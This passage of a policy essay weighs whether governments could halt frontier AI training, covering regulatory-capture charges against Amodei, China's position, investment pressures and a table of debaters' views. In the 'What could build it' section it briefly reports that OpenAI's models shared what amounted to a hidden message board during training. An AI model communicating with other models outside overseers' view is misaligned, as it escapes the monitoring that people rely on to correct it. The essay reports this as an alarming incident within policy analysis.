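Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The charge is plausible for some of the plan. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators, so it could easily comply with a law requiring them, while the same law might burden a competitor that had none.

The waiting period fits the charge less well, because it would delay a company's use of its own strongest model, and Anthropic is among the leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two more positions that would be odd for a company seeking protection, because industries usually lobby against them. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow every federal rule.

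Dave Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals serve Anthropic, but he wants the government to be tougher. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He argues that bank supervisors can work alongside bankers because the law puts them there and backs them with large fines. But he expects that an evaluator at Anthropic who has the same skills as its employees and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there.

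Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection by proposing to require evaluators by law and have government agencies, or testers they license, examine models. But evaluators could still be paid by the companies they assess. To prevent this, a regulator could charge every frontier company a fee and pay the evaluators itself.

Sacks and Karpf make similar accusations for opposite reasons. These affect political will, since voters who think the warnings are a sales pitch won't accept sacrifices because of them. The accusations don't affect whether a government could halt training, as inspectors could still read a power meter even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish.

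### China

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's September essay, which argues that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. Amodei says Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they escaped those risks, could "militarily dominate democracies". He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains which kind of lead he means. A better model does not by itself produce drones, which also need minerals, factories and trained soldiers.

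Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey its government. This objection is less convincing, because the passage he quotes covers both possibilities. He warns more convincingly that the race itself is dangerous, because if China's leaders believed the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack Taiwan or American AI projects while they still could.

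Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce a wider halt. In September he proposed coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" and stressed that compliance would be hard to verify. In November he again recommended working with China on safety while keeping export controls. Mowshowitz summarises him as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three bills to control chips.

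China's government has endorsed human control of AI in general terms. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says AI should always remain under human control. The following month, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety with the United States and other countries. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

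None of these statements commits China to stopping a training run. The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains, a position clearly aimed at American export controls. Beijing wants safer AI and a say in the rules, but it also wants AI used much more widely. In August 2025 China's cabinet published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 90% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

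An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that the pause Anthropic has discussed would require laboratories in several countries, including China and the United States, to stop together under effective verification. It also treats the proposal as part of Anthropic's longer strategy, which includes defence work and lobbying. If officials in Beijing see it the same way, a request from an American company that also supports export controls will not persuade them. A government could offer what the company can't, such as relaxed controls in return for inspections.

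### What wears support down

The most obvious obstacle is the money already committed to AI. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to over $3 trillion in future spending by Bloomberg's count, mainly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases, some lasting 30 years. A halt in training could lower the value of these commitments because the companies expect better models to bring in more customers, though they could still use the data centres to run existing models. If a halt cut the commitments' value by a fifth, the loss would be $600 billion, or about $4,600 for each American household. Foreign investors would bear part of the loss, but many voters would also lose money through pension funds that own the companies' shares.

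Companies that warn about the danger also need investors' money. Basu reports that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, described a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman delayed OpenAI's share sale until the company could make "confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Even if chief executives sincerely support a slowdown, their investors may demand that it end soon.

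The companies can also lobby for longer than most voters will pay attention. A ban would cost a few firms enormous sums every year, so they would have reason to keep fighting it, whereas its benefit would be preventing a disaster that many people never expected. In August 2025, investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. But Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and that groups favouring safety did well.

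Meanwhile, people are growing more dependent on AI. On the day of the White House accord, Trump launched America.gov, which uses AI to guide people to federal services. A halt that spared existing models would let the site keep running, but each new use of AI adds people who want the next version and have a reason to oppose a halt.

Military rivalry could end even a popular ban. A single intelligence report of a secret Chinese project would give the ban's opponents a strong argument for withdrawing, even if the report was wrong. American officials would have to decide whether to publish their evidence, and Chinese officials would face the same choice if they suspected a secret American project.

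A ban could also lose support because it succeeded. If it kept dangerous models from being built for ten years, a new generation of voters would see its drawbacks but no disaster. After programmers repaired most of the software affected by the year-2000 bug, many people concluded that the danger had never been serious. Scientists could counter this by continuing to study the risks in permitted models and publishing their findings. However, a long run of safe results would be some evidence that the ban was stricter than necessary.

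### What could build it

Accidents have already changed some minds. The Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the attack led to the discovery that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months during training. This alarmed many people further. But the same incidents did not persuade Trump to change course. The White House accord came after what Basu calls the most alarming run of safety failures yet, and it left the companies to police themselves.

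A worse accident might do more, especially if legislators already had a bill drafted. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver's bill for stricter drug testing was close to failing when Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress unanimously passed a strengthened version that October. The drug companies opposed much of the bill, but they could not defeat it once the public had seen photographs of the children. A ban on superintelligence might pass the same way, if the accident involved a system weak enough for people to stop.

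A legislature acting after a disaster might also choose the wrong remedy. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital, voters might demand tighter security or a ban on one product, neither of which would stop developers from training larger models.

Job losses could win a ban on superintelligence more supporters than any accident, since protecting workers was about as popular in the AP-NORC poll as human control. But a ban would protect few of today's workers. Theusch fears trucks that drive themselves day and night, which companies could probably build without training a larger general model. Workers who supported the ban to save their jobs might well stop supporting it if they lost those jobs to a permitted system.

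Elections could bring in a president who wants a ban, but not before January 2029. Until then, supporters of a ban could ask for measures that Trump might accept for other reasons. For instance, inspections that expose Chinese cheating appeal to people who distrust China as well as people who fear AI. If the inspections worked, they would also remove one of the best arguments against a halt, that nobody could tell whether China had stopped.

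AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with American rules and then extending them abroad, partly because weaker American models would leave Chinese companies with less to draw on. Starting at home would also give voters and inspectors some experience with the rules before a treaty. But it might provoke the objection, made in Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), that a slowdown helps China. If Chinese companies caught up during the first year, support could collapse before negotiations began. A law could reduce this risk by lifting the limits automatically if China refused to sign an agreement by a fixed date.

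### "Could not" and "should not"

Opponents of a halt often give reasons of both kinds together. The table separates the views of several people in the debate.

| | Could governments make a lasting halt work? | Should they? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, if the United States and China lead it | Yes |
| Lifland | It probably needs China's agreement | Yes, starting at home, unless China insists on racing |
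| Amodei | No | No, but they should slow development |
| Jerry Kaplan | Only by stopping all related research | No |
| Anton Leicht | A government could enact a pause | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Less and less as training gets cheaper | No, they should build resilience |

If China accepted a halt and inspectors could reliably check it, Amodei could no longer object that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He would still have the other two objections he gave in November, that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so his opposition to a halt depends more on how safe he thinks development can be than on what inspectors can do.

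The same test gives no clear answer about Trump's opposition. He cites China, which suggests an agreement might satisfy him, but he also rejects international control of AI and expects the winner of the race to win everything. Leicht's position would hardly change, because he already accepts that a government could act.

People also leave part of each other's argument unanswered. According to Roll Call, Casar described critics, some of them in the tech industry, who oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement because, they argue, it would not restrain other countries. Casar said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good reason for the government to set the rules, but it doesn't explain how an American rule would stop a Chinese company.

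Amodei and Lifland misunderstand each other. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is an objection to stopping while China carries on, and it has little force against Lifland's plan, which is to pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume if negotiations fail. Lifland treats Amodei's remark as a view about the best course of action and argues that a pause would be better. Someone who calls a pause infeasible would want to know whether negotiations would succeed, and Lifland doesn't show that they would.

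With the misunderstanding cleared up, Amodei and Lifland still disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An American lead of 6 to 12 months, extended by export controls, might provide much of that time without China's consent. Lifland wants many years, which no American lead could provide. Amodei doubts that governments could enforce an agreement with China, but they may not need one if he is right about the research. They would need one if Lifland is right, however hard it is to get.
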